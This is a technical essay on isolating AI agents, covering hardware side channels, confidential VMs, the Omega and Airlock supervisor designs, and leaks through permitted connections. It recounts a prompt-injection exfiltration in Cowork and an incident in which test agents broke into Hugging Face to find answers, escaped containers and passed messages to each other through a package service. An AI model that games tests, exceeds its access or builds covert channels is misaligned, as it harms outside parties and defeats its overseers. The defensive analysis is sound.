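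Flaws that vendors have already addressed can become exploitable again when combined. In 2025, researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam combined an older Intel flaw, L1 Terminal Fault, with incomplete Spectre-like code patterns. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this technique, called "L1TF Reloaded", leaked memory from virtual machines on public cloud services. An operator who assesses each flaw separately can miss this kind of attack.

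### Leaks that vendors leave to software

Intel (2025) told customers to install the Linux updates for VMScape and said existing mitigations on its processors could address the problem. Vendors respond differently to leaks from ordinary cache timing.

*TDXRay*, a paper by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, claims that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from a confidential virtual machine by watching its memory accesses. Intel, in its own document titled *TDXRay* (2026), calls this kind of observation "architecturally permitted" and says that software inside the virtual machine can prevent the leak. AMD, in a document with the same title, says that the techniques are known, documented and outside the threat model for its protected virtual machines, and recommends constant-time algorithms, among other practices.

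That is reasonable advice for developers of an encryption library, who have a small amount of code and know where the secrets are. But it is hard to apply to a script that an agent has just written, or to the large programs the agent downloads. And no coding practice inside a guest stops two cooperating guests from communicating.

### Memory cells that disturb their neighbours

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge and refreshes it many times a second. Accessing one row of cells very frequently can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. A guest can therefore change data in memory it cannot address.

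Giving guests separate physical memory addresses is not quite enough to protect integrity against Rowhammer, because memory cells belonging to different guests can still be next to each other on the chip.

Memory makers responded with circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. Servers also use error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits and detects many larger errors. These measures make attacks much harder, but some still succeed. In September 2025, ETH Zurich and Google researchers published Phoenix, an attack that flipped bits in all 15 of the SK Hynix DDR5 modules they tested. Refreshing memory three times as often stopped the attack but reduced performance by about 8%.

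### How an IOMMU confines devices

A disk controller or network card can copy data to and from memory without involving the processor. This direct memory access is fast, but it bypasses the page tables that confine programs, because the processor applies those tables only to its own accesses. If the host gives a guest direct control of a device, the guest might use it to read or overwrite the host's memory.

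An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) prevents this by translating the addresses that devices use:

1. The guest's driver tells the device where to put some data. It gives a guest-physical address, the only kind it knows.
2. The device sends a write request with that address and its own identifier.
3. The IOMMU uses the identifier to find the tables that the hypervisor prepared for this device, and translates the address.
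4. If the tables have no entry for the address, the IOMMU blocks the request and reports a fault.

Let *h* with subscript *A* again be the hypervisor's translation for guest *A*, and let *d* be the IOMMU's translation for a device that *A* controls. The host is safe from the device's memory accesses if

$$\operatorname{range}(d) \subseteq \operatorname{range}(h_A)$$

and that range contains none of the host's own memory. The device can then reach only what its guest could reach anyway.

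Two devices behind the same internal switch can sometimes exchange data without passing through the IOMMU. Linux groups devices that it can't separate and lets an operator assign the group only as a whole. The IOMMU also has to check interrupts, because a device requests the processor's attention by writing to a special address. The IOMMU must also be switched on, which on some machines depends on a firmware setting.

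### Giving a guest a whole graphics processor

A coding agent rarely needs a graphics processor (GPU), because its model runs elsewhere and its tools run on ordinary processors. An agent that trains or tests models does need one. The operator can give a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which is called passthrough. According to LinuxInsider, passthrough bypasses the host's operating system to reach nearly full speed.

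Passthrough changes what the guest can attack. A program on the host interprets every request to an imitated device, but with passthrough the guest's driver sends commands straight to the card. The card's circuits and firmware therefore become part of the boundary, and the IOMMU has to stop the card from accessing memory outside the guest's. The host also normally can't move or reclaim the guest's memory while the card may write to it, which makes it harder to fit many guests on one server. Firecracker as Agache and colleagues described it has no PCI bus, so it can't accept a graphics card, and operators who need one have to use a larger virtual machine monitor.

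Containers use the GPU driver in the host's kernel. Alex Zenla, founder of the isolation company Edera, told LinuxInsider that many such drivers are large, closed-source programs with full kernel privileges, so one bug can expose all of the host's memory. With GPU passthrough, the driver runs in the guest's kernel, and the same bug exposes only the guest. For hostile code, passthrough is therefore probably much safer than a container with a GPU and somewhat less safe than a microVM without one.

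Zenla also says that GPU security is ten years behind processor virtualization. She sells a product for this problem and gives no measurement, but research on graphics memory supports her broader claim that GPU security lags behind.

In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability in some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear their fast local memory between programs, so one program could read data that another had left there. The researchers used this to reconstruct a chatbot's answers.

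*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) extended Rowhammer to graphics memory. On an NVIDIA A6000, a professional card, the researchers flipped bits in the data of another user of the same GPU. One flipped bit in a model's weights could reduce its accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction, which on that card uses about 6% of the memory and slows machine-learning work by up to 10%.

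Both findings concern programs that share a card, so giving each guest its own card removes most of the risk they describe. On a card of its own, the attacker in *GPUHammer* could have damaged only its own model. The operator still has to clear the card's memory before the next guest gets it.

On some GPUs, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature can divide one card into as many as seven parts, each with its own computing units, memory and section of cache. This isolates guests much more strongly than letting them take turns on the whole card, but the parts still share firmware and a connection to the host.

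### Firmware outlives the guest

Firmware is software stored in the hardware. A server has boot firmware, processor microcode, a management controller that runs even when the main system is off, and separate firmware in its disks, network cards and GPUs. Much of this firmware can access the whole machine, so it is part of every guest's trusted computing base.

An ordinary guest has access only to emulated devices and can't reach the real firmware directly, so that firmware passes the test for belonging to the substrate. Passthrough makes this less certain because the guest can send any command to a real card, possibly including a firmware update. The card's firmware then passes only if the card rejects updates that its manufacturer hasn't signed, or if the host blocks them.

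Tenants who use the same hardware at different times still share its firmware, and deleting a virtual machine does not undo changes to that firmware. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium rented a physical server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the firmware of its management controller and returned the server. When Eclypsium later rented the same machine, the change was still there. IBM said it would reinstall this firmware between customers.

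### What the defences cost

An operator can stop guests from sharing a part, make the sharing harder to exploit, or repair particular flaws.

| Defence | What it stops | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant per host | Leaks between tenants running at the same time | Leaks between one tenant's guests, from guest to host, and through firmware | Unused capacity |
| No shared cores | Leaks through a core's own caches and predictors, if the host clears them before it reassigns the core | The large cache that all cores share, memory and disks | Lost throughput |
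| Cache partitioning | Guests pushing each other's data out of the shared cache | Predictors, memory and disks | A smaller cache for each guest |
| Coarser clocks | Fast and simple timing measurements | Repeated measurements and improvised clocks | Problems for programs that need exact time |
| Microcode and kernel updates | Flaws that someone has found and reported | Unknown flaws and ordinary cache timing | Restarts, and slower switching |
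| Dedicated accelerators | Leaks between users of one card | Firmware, and data left for the next user | Expensive cards standing idle |

Giving each tenant a whole host is the most thorough of these, and its price depends on the tenant's size. A tenant with one agent that uses 4 cores of a 64-core server pays for 16 times the cores it needs. With 12 such agents, it pays for only a third more than it needs. But those 12 agents still share hardware, so a dedicated host doesn't prevent them from using it to cooperate.

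Many processors run two threads on each core, and both use the core's caches and predictors. An operator can switch off the second thread, but if it had raised the core's throughput by 25%, the core loses a fifth of its throughput. The operator can lose less throughput by letting two guests share a core only if they belong to the same tenant. The Linux documentation recommends a processor setting called STIBP for complete protection against VMScape when both threads are in use. It prevents the two threads from influencing each other's branch predictions.

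Reserving a core permanently for one agent is unusually wasteful, because agents spend much of their time waiting for a model to respond. An agent that computes for one second and then waits nine leaves its core idle 90% of the time. The operator can let other workloads use the core during the waits, but then has to clear the core's caches and predictors at each switch.

Zenla says that Edera eliminates attacks that exploit shared hardware "because every workload gets its own kernel", and that the hypervisor can also assign tenants to particular cores. Separate kernels don't prevent these attacks, since VMScape affected guests that had their own kernels. Assigning cores helps, but all cores still share the large cache.

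Cache partitioning limits how much of the shared cache each guest can fill. It supports only a small number of partitions, often 16 or fewer, so a server with hundreds of microVMs has to put many guests in each. Firecracker's developers also recommend disabling the second thread on each core, choosing memory that resists Rowhammer, and turning off memory merging, in which the host saves space by keeping one copy of identical pages from different guests.

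Coarser clocks slow a channel but don't close it. If each timing measurement becomes ten times noisier, a receiver can average about 100 measurements to compensate. The illustrative channel above would then carry about 7 bits a second, which is still enough to leak a 256-bit key in 36 seconds. A program with two threads can also make its own clock by having one thread increment a counter that the other reads.

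Updates are usually the easiest defence and the first to apply, but they cover only known flaws, and researchers keep finding new ones. The Hacker News reports that ETH Zurich researchers showed in September 2025 that another processor optimisation, the stack engine, can leak information. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), a study of isolation boundaries, searched for such leaks systematically and found four previously unreported ones in tests of six processors.

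A developer who runs one agent on a laptop has no other tenant to worry about, so installing updates and keeping the GPU with the host are probably enough. A company that runs strangers' agents has good reason to stop different customers from sharing a core, and to offer whole hosts to customers with very valuable secrets. An AI laboratory that worries about its own agents cooperating needs to choose each agent's host based on what the agent can reach. Agents that hold secrets should run on different hosts from agents with network access.

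## Can the hardware protect a workload, or its supervisor, from the host?

Hardware can largely protect a workload or its supervisor from the host. Besides protecting the host from the guest, as an ordinary virtual machine does, a confidential virtual machine protects the guest from the host. The processor encrypts the guest's memory and blocks the host's software from changing it. This does nothing by itself to contain an agent, but it can help when the protected machine holds the agent's supervisor, the program that checks what the agent does, manages its credentials and keeps its logs.

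Confidential computing was built for people who rent machines from a cloud company. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article about AMD's version, lists threats to these customers, including a bug in the provider's software, a malicious insider, and a crash dump that contains private data. With confidential computing, the hypervisor still controls which guests run and how much memory they get, but it can't read the contents of that memory.

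### Encrypting memory and recording who owns it

AMD's current technology is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). As AMD (2020) describes it, each guest has its own random encryption key, which the hardware keeps in registers that software can't read. The chip encrypts the guest's data on the way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. The guest marks each page of its memory as private or shared. Network and disk traffic normally goes through shared pages, which the host can read, so the guest has to encrypt that traffic itself.

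Encryption hides data, but a hostile hypervisor could still overwrite it with junk or put back an old encrypted copy. A supervisor might then apply an old list of permissions that its owner had since tightened. AMD's rule is that if a guest can read a private page, it must read the value it last wrote there. To enforce this, the processor keeps a reverse map table with a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of memory. The table takes up 1/256 of the memory it covers, or 4 GB on a server with 1 TB.

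Let *g* and *h* again be the guest's and the hypervisor's address translations. When guest *A* uses address *v*, the guest-physical address is *x* = *g*(*v*) and the real page is *h*(*x*). If *r* looks up a page in the table, private access succeeds only if

$$r(h(x)) = (A,\, x,\, \text{valid})$$

The entry lists *A* as the page's owner, and the processor blocks writes from anyone else, including the host. The *x* in the entry stops the hypervisor from swapping two of the guest's pages or mapping two guest addresses to one page. The guest sets the "valid" mark, and it must do so only once for each address. If the hypervisor later points *x* at a different page, that page lacks the mark, and the guest gets an error instead of the wrong data.

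*Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports that these checks slow three sets of benchmarks by about 2 to 4%. Programs that do a lot of input and output may slow down more, because they have to copy data through the shared pages.

Intel's equivalent is TDX, or Trust Domain Extensions. AMD's design lets the hypervisor manage the second layer of address translation and has the hardware check the result. With TDX, an Intel-signed software module manages that layer for private memory, and the hypervisor has to call the module to add or remove pages.

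### An attestation exchange

A customer can't tell from outside whether the provider has switched any of this on. Attestation is meant to let the customer check. Suppose a company wants to run a supervisor in a rented SEV-SNP machine and keeps the key to the supervisor's encrypted disk on a key server in its own office.

1. The hypervisor gives the guest's startup code to the AMD secure processor, a separate controller on the same chip. The secure processor computes a hash of the code and of where it sits in memory. This code contains no secrets, because the host can read it.
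2. The guest starts and creates a public and a private key. It asks the secure processor for a report and supplies a hash of its public key and of a random number that the key server has just sent. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
3. The secure processor puts the startup hash, the firmware versions and the guest's hash into the report. It signs the report with a key that is unique to this chip and these versions, so old firmware can't pass itself off as new.
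4. The key server uses a certificate from AMD to check that the signature comes from a genuine AMD chip. It then compares the hashes and versions with the ones it expects.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the disk key with the guest's public key and sends it. The host passes the message along but can't read it.

TDX works in much the same way, except that a protected program on the same machine signs the report.

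The attestation report shows which software started and on what hardware. It doesn't show whether the software has flaws or whether an attacker has taken it over since, so a compromised supervisor can still obtain a valid report.

### Why a confidential machine does not contain an agent

AMD's threat model treats the chip and the virtual machine as trusted, and everything else on the server as potentially hostile. Someone worried about the agent has the opposite concern, because they distrust what runs inside the virtual machine. An agent in a confidential virtual machine can send a password to any address the network rules permit, just as it could from an ordinary one.

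An operator who moves an agent from an ordinary virtual machine to a confidential one can no longer inspect the guest's memory from the host to find out what the agent is doing. If the agent also encrypts its connections, the host can observe only where the traffic goes and how much there is. The host can still block traffic at its own network interface and stop the guest. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control of the processor and can shut a guest down without the guest's cooperation.

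For containment, the hardware is more promising as a way to protect the supervisor than the workload. A supervisor on the host is safe from the agent only until the agent escapes from its virtual machine, and the supervisor's logs would matter most at that point.

| Where the supervisor runs | Can a compromised agent alter it? | Can compromised host software alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| On the host | Yes, if the agent escapes from its virtual machine | Yes |
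| In the agent's confidential virtual machine, with the same rights | Yes | No |
| In the agent's confidential virtual machine, at a higher privilege level | Only through a flaw in the supervisor or the separation of levels | No |
| In a confidential virtual machine of its own | Only through a flaw in the supervisor or the firmware between the machines | No |

The "No" entries assume that the hardware works as designed. Two research groups have developed the arrangements in the last two rows.

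### Omega: several agents in one confidential machine

SEV-SNP can divide a guest into up to four privilege levels, and code at a higher level controls which memory pages the lower levels may use. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that uses three of these levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level, with a runtime and an orchestrator below it. The orchestrator starts the agents and checks their messages to tools and to each other against written policies. The agents and the model run at the lowest level. They have no direct network access, so every tool call must pass through the orchestrator. The model uses an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor with its own protected memory.

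Omega puts many agents in one machine because confidential virtual machines are slow to start and use a lot of memory. In the group's tests, one took about 18 seconds to boot, while Omega started an agent in roughly a tenth of a second and used less than a tenth of the memory that separate confidential machines needed.

The trusted computing base consists of the processor, the graphics processor, the monitor, the runtime and the orchestrator. The prototype's runtime is built on Linux and the orchestrator is a Python program, so most of the trusted code is outside the small monitor. All the agents run at the same privilege level and the runtime's page tables separate them, so a flaw in the runtime could expose one agent to another, much as a kernel flaw can expose one container to another.

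Omega's threat model assumes that the attacker controls the provider's hypervisor, host system, drivers, storage and network. Models, agents and tools are untrusted until Omega has computed and checked their hashes. After that, Bodea and colleagues assume that each component behaves as expected for its hash, and they don't defend against it being compromised later. A prompt injection changes what an agent does without changing its hash, so the policies have to deal with prompt injection.

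In tests of five kinds of attack, injected prompts succeeded 90 to 100% of the time without policies and never succeeded with them. The researchers wrote the policies for these particular attacks, and in one of the five the defense relied on the user to refuse a suspicious transfer. The tests are therefore good evidence that Omega enforces its policies, but weak evidence that an operator would think of the right ones. The policies also only partly restored useful work. The strongest model tested made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts without an attack, 71% under attack, and 81% under attack with policies.

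On a benchmark of web tasks, each turn with Omega took on average 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers. It took 5 to 20% less time than with one confidential machine per agent. These comparisons exclude the time spent computing hashes. Attesting the platform, the model and the agent took 8.3, 15.6 and 1.6 seconds respectively, though Omega can reuse most of those results.

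The biggest gap is that the prototype did not yet have the privilege-level isolation or the trusted boot, so nobody has shown that the barrier between agents and orchestrator works. Bodea and colleagues estimated from a separate measurement that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to a task, which seems plausible because an agent needs only a few switches per turn. They exclude physical attacks, side channels and denial of service.

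### Airlock: a separate machine for the supervisor

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the supervisor its own confidential virtual machine, using Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). It runs existing agents such as Claude Code without changes. This Airlock is unrelated to the proof-checking Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues.

Airlock moves emulation of the agent's devices from the host to the supervisor's machine. The agent's machine can reach the outside only through two devices, a socket connection and a file system, and the supervisor's machine serves both. Firmware beneath the two machines lets the agent's machine share memory only with the supervisor's machine, not with the host.

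When the agent opens a web page, the request goes to the supervisor, which checks the destination against the policy and opens the connection from its own network card. The agent has only fake credentials, and the supervisor replaces them with real ones in requests to approved addresses. An agent that takes over its own guest kernel can forge requests, but the supervisor applies the same checks to them.

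The supervisor also keeps a log in which each record includes a hash of the one before. It sends the records in batches to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries and never changes old ones. Each new encrypted web connection waits until the ledger has stored its record. File accesses don't wait, so an attacker who takes over the supervisor could hide the last few seconds of file activity, but not the earlier history. Anyone who reads the log has to trust Microsoft's service.

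Abdollahi and colleagues assume a stronger attacker than Omega does, one who controls both the agent's kernel and the host and can coordinate them. The trusted computing base is the hardware, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, including a complete Linux kernel. This is a lot of code, but a hostile agent can reach it only through the firmware and two devices.

The group ran 12 agent tasks six times each:

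| Set-up | Average time per task | Increase over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and supervisor in one confidential machine | 85.7 seconds | – |
| Two confidential machines | 91.4 seconds | 7% |
| Two confidential machines and the ledger | 95.0 seconds | 11% |

The increase is small mainly because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. Local work took 33% longer. Bulk transfers between the machines ran at less than half the baseline speed, and when a program required each small write to reach the disk immediately, the typical write took 2.5 times as long.

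The 7% figure is rough. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock, probably because the agent happened to take fewer steps in those runs. Some of the slowdown may have occurred because the agent's machine had two processors while the combined machine had three. The baseline was already a confidential machine, so the comparison doesn't include the overhead of confidential computing itself.

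No commercial processor with CCA was available, so the group used a small development board that imitates the protected mode in software. The board lacks the hardware that would enforce that mode, so the case for Airlock's security rests on its design. Porting Airlock to TDX would require changes to Intel's module, and the group expects porting it to SEV-SNP to be harder.

Airlock doesn't cover physical attacks, denial of service or the misuse of permitted services. It also leaves some covert channels open. The agent's machine still contacts the host when it reads certain device settings, and an agent that cooperates with the host could encode data in the values or timing of those contacts.

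### What the host and the manufacturer can still do

A customer who stops trusting the cloud company has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead. *RMPocalypse* (2025) found a flaw in how AMD processors set up the reverse map table. The flaw affected every processor generation that supported SEV-SNP and defeated all the confidentiality and integrity guarantees. AMD often fixes such flaws with firmware updates, but only after someone has found and reported them. Because the signing key depends on the firmware version, a key server can refuse a machine that hasn't installed the updates.

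The host can also observe a protected guest from outside. Besides the cache leaks that affect ordinary virtual machines, SEV-SNP can leak information through its encrypted memory. According to AMD's guidance on ciphertext visibility, the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same value. If a program repeatedly switches a setting at one address between "allow" and "deny", a host that can read the encrypted memory sees two values alternating and may work out which is which. Some newer AMD processors can hide the encrypted values from the host's software.

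No version of SEV guarantees that a guest will run, so a hostile host can stop a supervisor. In a design like Airlock, the agent's network access depends on the supervisor, so stopping the supervisor also cuts off the agent. The earlier log entries remain in the ledger. Airlock writes a record every ten seconds even when nothing happens, so a reader can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

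Bodea and colleagues put the limit for SEV-SNP at about 500 confidential virtual machines per server. If each agent needed one for itself and another for its supervisor, 250 agents would fill the server.

### Physical attacks on protected memory

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a running server's memory. They extracted private signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library (The Hacker News, 2025), even though the library used constant-time code and the AMD machine hid its encrypted values from the host's software. The attack affects both SEV-SNP and TDX and also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential graphics processors, according to SecurityWeek. Two similar attacks from the same year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory.

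AMD and Intel still consider physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason the company plans no mitigations for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change its earlier statement. The researchers recommend software countermeasures, which are likely to be expensive. There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

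AMD had already excluded attacks on a running server's memory connections in 2020, saying they were very complex and required a lot of local access and resources. The equipment for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000, so a lack of resources is no longer a good reason to exclude such attacks, although the attacker still needs physical access to the server.

Anyone who extracts an attestation signing key from one machine can sign a report for another that has no protection at all. A remote key server would accept that report until the manufacturer or the customer stopped trusting the key. A customer who fears the cloud company's own staff therefore can't rely on attestation alone, and also has to consider who can open the server. An AI company that runs an Airlock-like system on its own premises is in a better position, because its agents would need a human accomplice to open the server.

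## Can isolation fail while the boundary works as built?

Isolation can fail even when a sandbox blocks everything its policy forbids. If the policy permits a connection that can carry a user's files, the agent can send them to a stranger. Useful agents need connections. A coding agent downloads packages and edits a project on its owner's disk, and an office assistant reads documents and contacts other services. Each connection also gives the agent access to whatever the program at the other end can do at the agent's request.

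In the earlier formula, these openings belong to *A*(*p*), what the policy allows. Let *L* be the set of services, folders and other things that the policy lets the workload use, and let *F*(*d*) be everything the workload can bring about through item *d*. Then

$$A(p) \supseteq \bigcup_{d \in L} F(d)$$

The operator writes *L*, but someone else often determines *F*(*d*). Adding one entry to *L* can make *A*(*p*) much larger. *A*(*p*) can also grow without a policy change when a service on the list adds a feature.

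### Six common openings

| Opening | Why an agent's environment has it | What it adds to the workload's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Network destination | To call the model and fetch information | Every function the service offers, including uploads |
| Shared folder | To work on the user's own files | Whatever the host later does with those files |
| Credential | To act for the user in other services | Everything the account may do, until the credential expires or someone revokes it |
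| Package repository | To install software | Storage that other workloads may share, and the repository's own network access if the workload can misuse it |
| Tool server on the host | To use programs and databases outside the sandbox | Whatever the server will do with the rights of the user who started it |
| Control plane | To start, configure and stop the environment | The power to create or change environments, if the workload can give it orders |

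An agent can get around its sandbox by writing to a folder it shares with programs outside. Pillar Security did this with four coding tools (Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity) without breaking their sandboxes, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The agent wrote a file inside the project, as its sandbox permitted, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file. Vendors have issued patches, though Google downgraded the two findings about its own tools.

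Anthropic lets Cowork users share a folder as read-only, with full write access, or with permission to write but not delete. It also warns about symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. If software approves a path before following the link, a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside that folder. On Windows, only the user can attach a network drive to Cowork, and Anthropic calls this a security boundary. Without this restriction, the workload could extend *L* by itself.

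A July 2026 report found that an agent in Cowork's local version could reach files across a whole Mac, and there too the weak point was the shared folder. According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix. Cowork's newer cloud sessions can still reach local files through the desktop app, which must be online and serves only the folders the user has connected.

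Keeping a credential outside the sandbox prevents theft but not misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that in cloud sessions, the sandbox holds only session tokens that expire within hours. Anthropic's servers call the connected services, so the tokens for those services never enter the sandbox. An attacker who injects an instruction can't copy those tokens, but may still get the agent to use the services.

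Local tool servers get less protection. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user installs, and lets companies switch them off. A company can at least read a local server's code and stay on one version, whereas a remote server's operator can change what the server does after the customer has approved it. Tool servers also bring text into the model's context. In Anthropic's example, a GitHub connector passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned README.

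An agent rarely needs the control plane, but the agent's environment is often connected to it. Cloud machines commonly fetch their settings, and sometimes credentials, from an internal address. A workload that can reach this address may obtain the permissions of the machine it runs on. Cowork's cloud sandbox can't reach this or any other private or internal address.

### Files that left through an approved address

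Cowork's first public version allowed network traffic to only a short list of domains. Two days after its release, the security company PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that this restriction was not enough to stop a user's files from being sent out. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) described the finding on 14 January.

In the demonstration, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and then gives Cowork a document from the internet. The document contains hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a code that identifies the attacker's account to Anthropic's servers. Claude follows the instructions and uses the key to upload one of the user's files to Anthropic's own file service, so the file arrives in the attacker's account. Cowork never asks the user to approve anything.

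In Anthropic's summary, "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The virtual machine confined the code, and the egress proxy checked the request's destination against its list of allowed destinations. The proxy let the request through because it was going to Anthropic's API, which Cowork can't work without.

Cowork kept the user's credentials in the host's keychain, but this did not help here because the attacker supplied their own credential. *F*(*d*) therefore depends on both the service and *K*, the set of keys that might accompany a request. The allowlist fixed *d* but did not restrict *K*, which could include any key that anyone could place in a file.

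PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a second scenario, the more resistant Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so its tests show that the route existed but give little indication of how often an attack would have worked. Johann Rehberger had reported the same route in the claude.ai chat service before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged the problem without fixing it. Code in the chat service had no access to folders on the user's computer. Cowork could connect to those folders, so the same route could expose much more data.

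Anthropic had told users to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor quotes Willison's reply that this is unfair to non-programmers. The advice would probably have helped few users in this case, since the document hid its instructions in tiny white text.

### The fix, and what an allowlist grants

Anthropic added a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that reads requests to the company's API. The proxy passes a request only if it carries the session token issued to that virtual machine, so requests that use an attacker's key are rejected. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere on the workload's behalf. In the notation above, the fix reduces *K* to a single token and removes one function from *F*.

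Anthropic says the new proxy is in the guest because only the virtual machine has the information to determine where a request came from. On the server, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. That is a good reason not to put the check on the server, but a weaker reason not to put it on the host, which can also identify traffic leaving the virtual machine. A workload that became administrator in the guest could presumably bypass the proxy, and an attacker's key might then work again. In cloud sessions, all traffic passes through a proxy that is outside the sandbox and that the workload can't reconfigure. Anthropic says that proxy checks destinations and doesn't mention keys.

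Anthropic concluded that it had been wrong to think of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now thinks of each entry as granting access to every function that anyone can reach through the domain. This seems right, and it applies far beyond Anthropic's API. A site where an agent downloads code usually also accepts uploads to any account. An operator who approves the site for downloads has approved uploads too, unless something checks the type of request and the account.

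Checking afterwards is a poor substitute because, as Anthropic notes, when planted text leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

Anthropic also concludes that the software a company builds for itself is often its weakest layer, since the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor had all been dependable while its custom proxy failed. The case supports this less well than it supports the point about capabilities. The proxy enforced its rule, but the rule was too coarse, so a much older and better-tested proxy with the same rule would have passed the same request.

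### Agents that left through a package service

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's August technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents had no direct internet access, but some tasks require software packages, so they could use an internal package service, a copy of the product Artifactory. The service could reach the internet to fetch those packages, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to make it send other requests for them.

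Before this, a different kind of isolation had failed through the same service. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work separately. In May, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the package service asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and answered them, turning the service into a message board. They didn't need to exploit a vulnerability, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential that let them write to the service. Engineers rebuilt the service in early July and removed the credential, but agents resumed the exchange by putting their messages in folder names.

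The message board is a covert channel in software. It needed no shared processor, so putting each agent on its own physical server would not have affected it. It could also carry whole files, which would have taken a very long time through most of the cache channels in the previous section.

Restrictions on the agents also made them more likely to try this one opening. One of the first attempts to misuse the service came from an agent whose task required online documents that its sandbox blocked. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. In the hacking test, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

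### What isolated OpenAI's agents in July

The technical report differs from what earlier public information suggested. The Stack, relying on what OpenAI had disclosed by late July, reported that the design of the sandboxes was not the problem. An OpenAI engineer had also argued publicly for microVMs on 1 July, which could suggest that these agents ran in them.

Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately. On 9 July, two agents independently became administrator in the "parent virtual machine" of their sandbox. This shows that at least some containers ran inside a virtual machine and that both agents had got past theirs, though OpenAI doesn't explain how. One of the agents then tried to reach the internet directly, and the network controls blocked it. That is a good argument for enforcing network rules outside the container, although the agent still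 got out through the package service.

A kernel boundary failed ten days later, on 19 July. Agents running code in one of the package service's containers used a publicly known Linux flaw to gain administrator access to the machine underneath. From there they gained administrator control of a Kubernetes cluster, which is part of the control plane. They read 956 secrets from a cloud storage service for passwords and keys, and created public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's research systems to the internet.

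OpenAI says the events of 19 July played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended by 13 July. Agents had reached the internet by 8 July, a day before the first reported breakout from a container. So although container and kernel boundaries failed that month, the agents didn't need either failure to reach the internet.

### The requirements of August 2026

On 20 July OpenAI began requiring a microVM for every workload in this research environment. At first it blocked all outbound traffic from these workloads, and it later removed the package service from the environment.

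OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) set out broader rules. Stronger sandboxes are needed for workloads that run model-written or other untrusted code, and for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. Such software would include a program that opens files an agent has produced. For higher-risk workloads, OpenAI designed the network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or another internal network.

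Suppose an attacker controls the components in a set *X*, and let *N*(*X*) be the forbidden networks that the workload can then reach. The last requirement says that

$$N(\{c\}) = \varnothing \quad \text{for every single component } c$$

The July design did not meet this condition, because with the package service as *c*, the workload could reach the whole internet. OpenAI could meet the condition by putting the service behind a separate firewall that permits traffic only to the public package sites. An attacker would then have to take over both the service and the firewall to reach anything else.

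The technical report describes two layers of network control of this kind, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. It adds that a compromised service must not be able to change its own network boundary. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the service could remove the cluster's controls from inside the sandbox.

This is a large improvement, but the condition doesn't cover two compromised components, and agents in July chained several flaws. A single flaw can also open both network layers if they run the same software.

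The August requirement also concerns unauthorised access. In the Cowork leak, *X* was empty because the attacker controlled no component, and the data went to an approved destination. In the May message board incident, the agents had also compromised nothing and wrote to a service they were allowed to use. A design can fully satisfy the requirement and still permit both incidents, so operators also have to examine what the permitted services do.

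OpenAI had started but not finished implementing the requirements when it announced them. Many workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to the new environments, and OpenAI was still developing tools that would use its own models to test the boundaries continuously. OpenAI had also tested and validated the July sandbox without finding the flaws in the package service.

### Did the agents need a live package service?

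Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for supplying packages. In his view, an agent should ask people or other agents outside the sandbox to put the packages in a read-only location. He also said that high-security tests normally use a hardware data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction.

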